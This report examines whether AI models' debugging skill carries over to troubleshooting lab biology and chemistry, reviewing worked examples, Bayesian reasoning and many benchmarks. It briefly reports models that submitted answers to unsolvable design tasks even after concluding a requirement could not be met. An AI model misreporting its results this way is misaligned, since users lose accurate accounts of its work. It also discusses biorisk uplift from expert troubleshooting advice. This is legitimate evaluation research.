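# Whether AI Troubleshooting Skill Transfers Between Software, Laboratory Biology and Chemistry

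## The question and the background it needs

Troubleshooting is finding out why something failed and what change would make it succeed. In software it is called debugging. Laboratory biologists troubleshoot when an experiment gives no result, and chemists do when a synthesis gives too little of the desired product. AI models now help people in all three domains, and it is an open question whether they use one general ability or separate bodies of knowledge. The question matters in practice because researchers can measure how well a model debugs code cheaply and safely, while measuring its skill in laboratory work is slow and, for the most dangerous work, may be unsafe or unlawful.

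### Three routine failures

In the textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller works through a small program that should sort the numbers a user types in. When the user types 11 and 14, the program prints 0 and 11. Zeller suspects the sorting step, pauses the program just before it, and finds that the list already contains a stray 0 as well as 11 and 14, and that its length is recorded as three. The length comes from a count that includes the program's own name, so it is always one too high. The sort therefore puts the 0 first, and the program prints only the first two numbers, which leaves out 14. Zeller subtracts one from the count, and the program then prints 11 and 14. A University of Washington textbook describes debugging in general as this kind of search, from a reported failure back to the defect that caused it. In a large program, the search may have to cover millions of lines.

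The biological example is the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, a standard way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. A student mixes the original DNA with primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts), an enzyme that does the copying, and the building blocks the enzyme needs. A machine then heats and cools the tube 25 to 35 times. Afterwards the student runs the contents through a gel, where copied DNA should appear as a band, but sometimes there is no band. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a teaching article, attributes this mainly to conditions that are too strict, such as a temperature at which the primers cannot bind to the DNA. The primers may also have folded on themselves, or the student may have left something out.

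A control narrows the possible causes. If a second tube, with DNA and primers that have worked before, also comes out blank, the likely cause is the shared ingredients or the machine. The student can then make up fresh ingredients and swap them in one at a time until a band appears, though each round of swaps takes another run and another gel. Even then, the student may not find a cause. One of the eight answers on the *Hobert lab wheel of PCR troubleshooting*, a joke spinner on a University of San Diego website, is that nothing was wrong and the student should repeat the reaction. Unlike Zeller's program, which fails in the same way every time he runs it, a PCR can give a different result when repeated.

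In the chemistry example students make isopentyl acetate, an ester (a class of compounds that often smell of fruit) with the smell of bananas. They start from acetic acid and isopentyl alcohol and add sulfuric acid as a catalyst, which speeds the reaction up. A student who mixes equal amounts will convert only about 67% of the starting material, however long the mixture stands. More catalyst will not help either. The reaction also runs backwards, and it settles where the two directions balance. Reed College's *Synthesis of Isopentyl Acetate* gives the equilibrium constant, the number that fixes this balance, as about 4. If the student starts with one unit each of acid and alcohol, and x is the fraction of the alcohol that has turned into ester, the mixture settles where

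x² / (1 − x)² = 4,

which gives x = 2/3. With three units of acid to one of alcohol, the condition becomes x² / ((1 − x)(3 − x)) = 4, and x rises to about 0.90. That matches the 90% in UMass course notes, where a 70% yield counts as too low for most syntheses. Removing the water that forms along with the ester would also help. Using extra acid has a cost of its own, since the student then has to separate the leftover acid from the product.

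These are textbook cases, and a leading model of 2026 would probably get all of them right, if only because the answers have been in print for years. Most failures in working laboratories and software companies are less clear-cut. If a model is very good at finding defects in programs it has never seen, should we expect it to be good at diagnosing unfamiliar blank gels and low yields too?

### How models learn and how researchers score them

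The models in this report are language models, programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text in reply. In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. That collection can include discussions of software bugs and protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Developers seldom publish exactly what it contains, so an outsider who sees a model give a good diagnosis often cannot tell whether the model worked out the answer or its training data contained something very similar.

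In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward the answers or actions that succeed. This requires a way to check success, which is much easier in some domains than in others. A computer can determine within seconds or minutes whether a repaired program passes its tests. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Developers can therefore give a model huge numbers of checked attempts at debugging, but they cannot do the same with PCR unless they replace the laboratory with something quicker, such as written questions with known answers.

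Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A raw score means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are, so many benchmarks come with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same tasks. These baselines can be surprisingly low. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, built a test of practical virology problems and gave each virologist questions from their own areas of expertise. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the virologists averaged 22.1%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, reports expert baselines of 44% for troubleshooting questions in biology and 38% in chemistry.

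So a model can beat the experts with a score that would fail a student in most examinations. The meaning of "expert level" also depends on which expert score is used for comparison. SecureBio reports the average virologist's score, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the 80th percentile of human experts, 36.4%, on another biology troubleshooting test. A model that matched the average expert could still score below the 80th percentile, so "expert level" refers to different standards on different tests.

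### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest in the question comes from people who assess dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of AI models that could help someone cause serious harm. Harmful projects, like harmless ones, get stuck when a step fails and nobody present can see why. Written instructions often do not solve the problem, because procedures depend partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

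In an ordinary laboratory, people get past such obstacles by asking colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account remembers showing colleagues pictures of cells and gels as a doctoral student and discussing possible next steps. Someone who works in secret, or without training, has few colleagues to ask, and a capable model might take their place. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, uses human experts' scores on biology troubleshooting tests as thresholds for concern. The worry is that a model near expert level could help people with little laboratory experience to repair failed experiments. Developers can't easily remove only the harmful part of the skill because, as SecureBio points out, specialised troubleshooting advice applies equally well to benign methods and to those that could cause harm.

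It is less certain how much such advice helps beginners. In internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, since the more diligent novices may simply have asked more questions. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined transcripts from a 2025 study in which models had given novices little help. One explanation was that text cannot convey tacit knowledge. They found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, and that the accuracy of advice had risen by 2026. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, the quality of a model's troubleshooting is worth tracking closely, because developers can improve it even if novices' manual skills stay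 the same.

It is difficult to track because a direct test would have somebody attempt dangerous work with a model's help. Laws and treaties restrict such work, and few responsible researchers would want to run the test. Even a written test carries some risk, because good questions and answers about how a weapon project fails are useful to someone attempting one. SecureBio left a small portion of virology material out of its test as too hazardous, and the UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check those results.

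Researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, on the grounds that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such tests are safe to run, but someone still has to produce the data at a bench.

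Debugging has few of these problems. Researchers can give a model thousands of broken programs and score the repairs automatically, and others can repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Whether such a rise is an early warning of what models will soon do in the laboratory depends on how much the domains have in common.

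### Three candidate answers

Troubleshooting in every domain may depend on a single shared capability, so that improving it in one domain improves it in all of them. Zeller gives some reason to take this seriously. He treats debugging as the scientific method on a small scale, and tells programmers to approach a failing program as if it were a natural phenomenon. He wants a way of finding causes that requires no experience of earlier errors. If troubleshooting depends mostly on such a method, a model that has mastered it on code has learned much of what a biologist or a chemist needs to troubleshoot experiments.

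The same chapter also contains the opposite picture. Zeller opens with a debugging guru who asks "Did you try X?" and is right, because the guru has seen many errors before. Laboratories have people like this too. They may know that very old DNA often accumulates substances that block PCR, and that adding the protein bovine serum albumin may help. Practice on sorting programs would not teach them that. On this view, troubleshooting skill is mostly domain knowledge, meaning facts and experience that help in only one domain, so a model has to acquire it separately for each.

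Models may also use the same reasoning in every field but be limited by what they know about each one. In the ester synthesis, for example, any good problem-solver given the equilibrium constant could work out that the yield cannot pass two-thirds, that more catalyst will not help, and that more acid will. A model without that fact, or without the idea that the reaction runs both ways, may reason without error and still tell the student to wait longer.

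The answers make different predictions about scores and about transfer, which is improvement in one domain that comes from training or practice in another.

| Observation | One shared capability | Separate domain knowledge | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of many models in software, biology and chemistry | They rise together | They can come apart | They mostly rise together, with gaps where a model lacks local facts |
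| Extra training on code alone | Troubleshooting improves in every domain | Only debugging improves | Every domain improves, the laboratory ones by less |
| Removal of biology text from pretraining | Biology suffers no special harm | Biology suffers and the other domains do not | Biology suffers most, even in a model that reasons well |

Troubleshooting skill may be a mixture of shared reasoning and domain knowledge, but almost any pattern of results will fit that view if nobody says beforehand how large the shared part is. To make it testable, a researcher has to predict how much of a gain in debugging should carry over to diagnosing a blank gel, and how much of the remaining gap should close when the model receives the missing facts. Those facts should help a strong reasoner more than a weak one. If they help both equally, the case for shared reasoning is much weaker.

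## What troubleshooting consists of, and which parts could be shared

How far debugging skill should carry over to the laboratory depends on what troubleshooters do. Zeller's search for the stray 0, a student's search for the cause of a blank gel and a chemist's search for lost yield follow much the same steps. The troubleshooter needs to know how the system behaves when it works. They list the faults that could have caused the failure, choose a test whose result would differ depending on the fault, and revise the list after seeing the result. Then they try a repair and check that it fixes the original failure.

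| Step | Sorting program | Blank PCR gel | Low yield of ester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know normal behaviour | The program should print 11 and 14 | A band should appear on the gel | Equal amounts of acid and alcohol settle at about 67% |
| List possible faults | Faulty sort, wrong input list, wrong count | Temperature too high, folded primers, missing ingredient | Reaction stopped early, balance already reached, product lost in purification |
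| Choose a test and update | Pause before the sort and read the list | Run a tube with DNA and primers that have worked before | Measure the mixture twice, some time apart, to see if it is still changing |
| Repair and check | Subtract one from the count and run again | Make up fresh ingredients and run another gel | Use three units of acid to one of alcohol and measure the yield |

The first column describes a procedure that is the same for all three failures, while the other columns depend on domain knowledge. A programmer who has never worked with DNA could agree with every step and still not know what to write in the "Blank PCR gel" column.

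### Weighing faults and choosing tests

Probability theory gives the procedure an exact form. Before a test, the troubleshooter gives each possible fault h a prior, P(h), the probability that it is the cause. The test then produces a result e. The likelihood, P(e | h), is the probability of that result if h is the real fault. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each fault after the test:

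P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over every fault on the list. In words, multiply each prior by its likelihood, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. A student with a blank gel thinks of three possible faults: a spoiled ingredient that all the tubes share (prior 0.5), a temperature too high for these primers (0.3) and damaged DNA (0.2). The control, a tube that should have worked, is blank too. A spoiled ingredient would make the control blank 90% of the time. Either of the other faults would leave it blank only 20% of the time, through some separate mishap. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.04. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.55, gives posteriors of about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so the student should replace the shared ingredients first.

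A second student does not know what the control means and assigns a likelihood of 0.5 under every fault. The posteriors equal the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the student learns nothing from a good experiment. A third student has the meaning backwards and assigns 0.2 to the spoiled ingredient and 0.9 to the other two faults. The posteriors are then 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, so the student adjusts the temperature. All three students apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in what they know about the control.

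The same quantities help to decide which test to run. Entropy, H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h), measures in bits how uncertain the troubleshooter is, and it is zero when one fault is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(e) × H(after e).

The first student starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty. A blank control, which has a probability of 0.55, would reduce this to 0.86 bits, and a control with a band would reduce it to 1.37. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.09 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits. For the second student the gain is zero, so there is no reason to run the control. The gain also has to justify the time and materials the test takes, which are much greater for a gel than for a paused program.

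Few people at the bench work this out on paper, and a language model need not either. The formulas are useful here because they separate the inputs from what the troubleshooter does with them. The priors and likelihoods come from the domain, while the arithmetic is the same in every domain. The list of faults is also an input, and a fault missing from it effectively has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

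The same troubleshooting step can draw on both general skill and domain knowledge. Klahr and Li (2005) divide scientific discovery into generating hypotheses, designing experiments and evaluating evidence, and they allow for both kinds of knowledge in each phase. For example, knowing that an experiment needs a control is general, but choosing DNA and primers that make a good control takes some biology.

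### Teaching the procedure to people

If the procedure is separable from the facts, people who learn it in one domain should be able to use it in another. Klahr and Carver (1988) tested this with children in *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum*. In pilot studies, pupils on two courses in Logo, a programming language for beginners, did not discover effective debugging on their own. Klahr and Carver then broke debugging into its component skills and taught these explicitly. Afterwards the children could use the skills to find mistakes in written directions unrelated to programming.

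This is a real precedent for a shared capability, but the transfer was between similar tasks. Lee and Pennington (1993) note in *The Effect of Experience on Across-Domain Transfer of Diagnostic Skill* that critics thought the training and transfer problems looked too much alike. Klahr came to a similar view, and he and Chen later listed the experiment among those in which the gap between learning and transfer was "quite narrow". Written directions also require hardly any new facts, since most children already know what it means to turn left.

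Lee and Pennington chose a second domain, electronics, that did require new facts. They recruited eight graduate students with an average of 9.9 years of programming experience and no knowledge of electronics, and eight graduate students of English literature who knew neither programming nor electronics. The two groups had similar scores on a standard graduate admissions test. Everyone received information sheets on how program statements and circuit elements should behave, and could ask for more information. The students then looked for the faulty line in five programs and the faulty element in five simulated circuits.

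Raters who did not know each participant's group scored each solution from 0 to 3. Random testing scored 0, working steadily forwards or backwards scored 1, and concentrating on a suspicious area scored 2. Comparing the expected and actual output and working out which elements could cause that particular difference scored 3. The programmers averaged 2.8 on both programs and circuits. The literature students averaged 1.5 on both, although they too could solve the problems.

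So years of debugging seem to have given the programmers a strategy they could apply to circuits once they had the facts. But the experiment had only 16 participants, and people who choose to spend ten years programming may have been systematic thinkers to begin with. A simulated circuit is also much closer to a program than a tube of DNA is, because clicking on any element shows the result up to that point. Still, Lee and Pennington used the right design for this question by giving participants the domain knowledge and then looking at what differences remained.

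### Where models go wrong in code

Failed attempts by models offer a different kind of evidence. The errors can suggest whether a model reasoned badly or lacked knowledge, though they are often hard to classify. A model that reasons badly will probably skip tests or ignore results it already has, while one that lacks knowledge will probably misread results or never think of the right fault.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 100 reported software problems. Each model tried each problem three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed. The researchers labelled each failure by hand with its earliest decisive mistake. The model missed a part of the code that needed changing in only 17 failures (7%). In 90 (37%), it found the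 right place but wrote a partial or misguided repair. In another 71, it misunderstood the problem, and in 40, the benchmark's tests rejected a plausible repair.

Of the 71 misunderstandings, 27 look like failures of reasoning, in which the models followed a misleading suggestion in the bug report or an old comment in the code. In one case, a user suggested capping a threshold at 1, and Gemini did so. The human developers ignored the suggestion and set the threshold to infinity, which guaranteed that the resulting curve would start in the right place. The other 44 are in a category that combines misinterpretation with lack of domain knowledge, though it would be useful to separate the two. One of them concerned a web request that asks for a page's headers without its contents. Gemini removed the contents but left behind a header that could give the wrong length. To avoid this, it needed to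 know a rule from the web standards that was not in the bug report.

Other studies differ on how well models find faults. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined bugs that the ten top-ranked systems on the same benchmark consistently failed to fix even though they had already seen the fixes. In 16 of 30 such cases, the systems did not find the faulty code. These bugs were unusually hard for the systems, so the share should be higher than among ordinary failures. *SHERLOC* (2026) examined 55 cases in which the model failed to identify the faulty file. In 22 of them, the model explored the right area, often opening the right file, but then chose another. Those 22 failures look more like poor judgment between candidate files than poor search. Knowledge of the software may also matter, since the failure rate was 11% on Django, a well-known web framework that supplied the most test cases, and 21% on the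 plotting library matplotlib.

Tasks in which the model only has to name the faulty part are more informative about diagnosis, because a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still repair it badly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated failures in online systems made up of many small services, where a fault in one makes others misbehave. The same agent software investigated 500 incidents, naming the wrong service in 104 of them when it ran on Qwen 3.5 Plus and in 50 when it ran on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers classified the mistakes in all 154 failures by hand and often found several in one run.

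Some failures involved a skipped step. Qwen never compared the incident with a healthy period in 54 of its failures (52%), against 13 (26%) for Sonnet. Misreadings, such as confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it, appeared in 64 of Qwen's failures (62%) and 43 of Sonnet's (86%). The counts are a fairer comparison than the percentages because Sonnet failed less often. They show that the stronger model improved more in its procedure than in its interpretation of signals, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

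Both models also tended to blame the service with the most dramatic symptoms when one with milder symptoms was at fault (42% of Sonnet's failures and 33% of Qwen's). *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to find the exact code responsible for a failure in a distributed system, likewise reports that agents have trouble when the evidence is weak or the failure crosses from one component to another.

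### Where models go wrong in biology and chemistry

A similar pull toward the dramatic symptom appears in biology. *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using ProtocolQA2 among other benchmarks. In ProtocolQA2, the agent reads a protocol and a description of a failure, then names the step at fault and a change that would fix it. On 62 questions, each with about 17 graded runs, 280 of 1,060 answers were wrong. In most of these, the agent blamed a step that stood out but was standard, put the fault at the wrong step, or made only partial use of the protocol's controls. In others, it focused on a second oddity, overlooked a missing or swapped reagent, restored the wrong original value, or trusted a reference value that someone had altered.

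Hou and colleagues class these as errors of diagnosis, which leaves open whether reasoning or knowledge failed. The missing reagent and the altered value point to a gap in knowledge, because an agent is unlikely to notice either unless it knows what should be there. Partial use of the controls could reflect careless reasoning about the information available, or the agent may have been like the second student, who sees the control but cannot tell what it rules out. The error over the conspicuous step could also be either kind. A good troubleshooter doesn't assume that the first odd-looking thing is the cause, but it takes some laboratory experience to know that an odd-looking step is normal. In the software incidents, an agent could check what was normal in the records from before the failure, but with a written protocol it mostly has to rely on what it already knows.

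The errors were also concentrated, with 14 of the 62 questions accounting for 191 of the 280 wrong answers. Random slips would be spread more widely, so those questions probably either required something the agent lacked or contained a trap it consistently fell for.

For chemistry, the evidence comes mostly from planning and prediction, which need some of the same judgements as troubleshooting. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with access to chemical software on 1,078 tasks. GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545 out of 1. In one task, it had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction. It considered whether an additive might bind to the catalyst and stop it working, and dismissed the idea as "speculative". It predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

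Here the right fault was on the list, but GLM-5.3 gave it too little weight. It could not have worked out from the wording of the task how badly that additive harms that catalyst, because that is a fact of chemistry. A more cautious reasoner might still have lowered its estimate. The mistake was typical. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions by the 14 models came within 10 percentage points of the actual yield. Every model was too optimistic on average. This may be because chemists publish more of their successes than their failures, so reactions work more often in the text the models learned from than they do in the lab.

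Knowledge can even make a model do worse. In another set of tasks, the models looked for good conditions for the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, a common way of joining two carbon fragments, and received the measured yield after each choice. One of the conditions they chose was the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium catalyst and changes how it behaves. In most tasks, triphenylphosphine, an old and simple ligand, had the highest average yield. The three models with the best overall scores began with the ligands XPhos or SPhos, rarely tried triphenylphosphine, and did worse than most of the weaker models. They probably had such strong priors about good ligands that they didn't run the test that would have corrected them.

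In some of the errors that Liu and colleagues describe, the models had the facts they needed but ignored the result of a check, which would be a mistake in any domain. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was trying to identify a compound, a tool showed that its leading candidate had the wrong molecular formula, but the model still ranked it first, above a candidate with the right formula. Seven design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. The models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met.

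### Supplying the procedure or the facts

Because so many errors fit both explanations, it helps to give a model one kind of help and see which errors go away. Lu and colleagues gave existing agents help with the procedure, using two aids that did not contain the answer. One was an instruction to audit the investigation and check the verdict against the evidence before committing to it. The other was an overview of the available data. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In one set of 400 incidents, it rose from 43.5% to 47.6% with the instruction alone, and to 52.5% with both aids.

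On another benchmark, the share of runs in which an agent gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. The share in which it misread what a signal meant did not change significantly (11.8% to 13.6%). This would be expected if procedure and knowledge are separate parts of troubleshooting, since a reminder to look at the evidence can make an agent look without giving it the knowledge to interpret what it finds.

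The equivalent test in biology was less conclusive. Hou and colleagues built a set of aids for protocol questions. The aids suggested relevant written guides from a catalogue and included three checks on the answer: whether it named one concrete change, whether it matched the protocol, and whether the change would explain the symptom. The researchers tested the aids with three supervising models, which determined when to intervene. With two of these, scores rose by 1.1 and 3.5 points, and both results were compatible with no effect. With the third, scores rose by 6.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.8. But that supervisor performed the three checks so poorly that the researchers had it skip them, so its gain could not have come from checking answers. The gain may have come from the suggested guides, which contain domain knowledge.

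Results from supplying facts support the same conclusion, with some caveats. On a benchmark of DNA and protein sequence calculations, Hou and colleagues' agent scored 90.8% on held-out questions with a guide to the benchmark's conventions and 77.4% without it. The guide drew on the benchmark's published scoring code, however, so some of the gain came from knowing how answers were scored. In software, Jiang and colleagues found that warnings about incomplete bug reports and strict formats fixed many attempts that had failed on unstated requirements. Prompts did not fill gaps in domain knowledge, and the researchers recommend giving agents access to the relevant documentation.

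Chemical software supplies both facts and calculations. Without these tools, GLM-5.3's score in Crucible fell from 0.545 to 0.239, and the score of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the lowest-scoring model with tools, fell from 0.302 to 0.148. The 14 models were also much closer together without tools, ranging from 0.129 to 0.242. Better models tended to gain more from tools, as expected if reasoning is shared, but the pattern is loose. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored lowest without tools but gained 0.275 with them, nearly as much as GLM-5.3. The comparison also doesn't isolate knowledge, because some tasks are impossible without tools. For example, a model that cannot run experiments cannot earn credit for finding the best reaction conditions.

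### A trace of error detection inside a model

A shared capability might also show up in a model's internal activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers broke down the internal activity of their model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of components called features. One feature became active on mistakes in code, including misspelled variable names in several programming languages and errors such as division by zero. Strengthening this feature made the model produce an error message for a program that had no bug, and suppressing it made the model carry on as if a faulty program worked.

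The feature detected more than spelling errors in code, but it did not transfer in the only comparison outside code, which used misspellings in ordinary English. Claude 3 Sonnet is also several generations old. Noticing that something is wrong is only the start of troubleshooting, and the student with the blank gel has already done that. Researchers could learn more by looking for features that respond to a buggy program, a protocol with a wrong temperature and a synthesis with a poisoned catalyst, then suppressing those features to see whether diagnosis gets worse in all three domains or only in one.

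## How troubleshooting is tested in software, biology and chemistry

Comparing many models' troubleshooting skill across the three domains requires benchmark scores, and what those scores mean depends on how each test works. In most software tests, a model works on a real program and can run it, whereas in most biology and chemistry tests it reads a description of a failure and writes one answer.

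### Software: repairing real programs

The best-known software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report and the project's code from before a developer dealt with the report, and has to change the code. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in two sets that the model never sees. The old code failed the tests in the first set and passed those in the second. A developer has already solved each problem, so a human with enough time and knowledge of the project could in principle score 100%.

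OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter 1,699 older problems down to 500, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, the tests for one problem, in a tool that draws diagrams of programs, require a new function called get_annotation. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems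 that were hard for o3, but the roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original repairs or exact details of problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting, edit_only, that the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A rising score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore reflect better memory as well as better debugging.

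FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is a newer alternative. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the model's change, so the grading covers style, the quality of the model's own tests and whether the model changed more than necessary. In the version that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes, an agent works alone on one issue in an isolated computer environment and is graded on hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In the comparison that Anthropic published the next month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

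Neither benchmark tests debugging alone. A model that finds and repairs a fault can still lose marks on FrontierCode for poor style. The diagram problem in SWE-bench Verified was a request for a new feature, so there was no failure to diagnose.

### Biology: finding a planted error

To make a ProtocolQA question, the writer introduces an error into a published protocol, describes the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple-choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Experts had scored about 79% on the multiple-choice version. Different experts took the two versions, but much of the gap is probably because it is easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one.

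Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, doubt that artificial errors of this kind resemble real ones. They also point out that a person whose experiment failed could look up the correct protocol. A model with web access could do the same, and the test would then measure searching instead of diagnosis. OpenAI blocked certain websites and checked the models' browsing for cheating.

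ProtocolQA2 is a harder successor to ProtocolQA, with 125 questions that require written answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as part of a larger set of biology tests. Experts took longer protocols, some of them unpublished, and made a change to each that would clearly ruin the result, such as a different incubation temperature. The model must name a single error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several and could score by listing everything that might be wrong. In the lab, though, a short list of possible causes is often the right place to start.

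BioLP-bench adds harmless changes to a protocol along with a mistake that would make the experiment fail, and the model has to find that mistake (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). The test covers 11 techniques, including PCR, and another model grades the written answers. The harmless changes make it a good test for a weakness that Hou and colleagues saw in their agent, which often attributed failures to steps that stood out but were standard. Graduate students who took the test scored about 38%.

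ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench are supposed to measure similar things, but they can give very different results for the same models. Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, pointed out such inconsistencies in an online discussion. In one example from it, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. Ivanov wrote that nobody knew the cause. Both models are old now, but if two biology tests can give such different results, a gap between a software test and a biology test does not by itself show that the domains need different abilities.

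The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of which include images. Ho and Berg consider it more informative than ProtocolQA because its writers tried to test tacit knowledge and to ask questions whose answers could not be found online. Virologists averaged 22.1% on this SecureBio test, even with internet access. The scores that developers report for it do not always cover the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full benchmark and leaves out the 172 that require images. OpenAI used a different SecureBio set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, on which the average human score was 40%, nearly double the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

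OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers recommended changes to its testing, partly to have questions that models could not have seen in training. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used, and had to alter several steps significantly if a protocol came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a subtle or realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and described the resulting failure. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a threshold. These questions are probably closer to real laboratory problems than ProtocolQA's are, but the procedure always contains an error, which a student whose gel comes out blank cannot assume.

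### Tasks from changes that scientists made

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments, rather than planted errors. The scientists kept their protocols on Benchling, a laboratory software platform whose maker built the benchmark. Comparing the published version of a protocol with the scientist's version shows what the scientist changed and which later steps had to change as a result. The researchers turned these differences into 149 tasks based on 96 protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years' experience reviewed each task, and the researchers kept only highly rated tasks.

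The model receives a protocol and a question in the words a scientist might use. It can search the web, and then writes one answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, grades the answer against a list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight w for its importance and receives a grade g of 0, 1 or 2, and the score is

Σ w × g / (2 × Σ w),

so an answer that earns full marks on every criterion scores 1.

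Only 29 tasks mainly test troubleshooting. In these, something has gone wrong, and the model has to identify probable causes and either a remedy or a test to distinguish between the causes. Another 38 tasks involve checking a plan for mistakes, and 35 involve interpreting a result. The other 47 cover record-keeping, adapting a procedure, calculations and follow-up experiments.

Nine models each attempted every task ten times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2% (confidence interval 56.8% to 61.5%), and the others ranged from 47.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Refusals and badly formatted answers scored zero, so some of the lower scores reflect problems other than poor laboratory reasoning. GLM 5.2 averaged 36.9%, but 12.1% of its answers were badly formatted. Counting only valid answers would raise its average to about 42% and, if every model were scored this way, move it from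 eighth place to fifth.

Scores also depend on the grader. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks, every model's average score rose, and its own rose the most, by 10.6 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Sivakumar and colleagues did not have human experts take the test, so the models' scores can't be compared with an expert baseline.

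Models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or on judging which explanation an expert would find most likely. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest this may explain weaker results in troubleshooting and in adapting procedures. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on an informal analysis of failures, and they did not measure the effect of tacit knowledge. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes some typical mistakes. Models accepted measurements without considering calibration, treated samples as pure despite visible evidence that they were not, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

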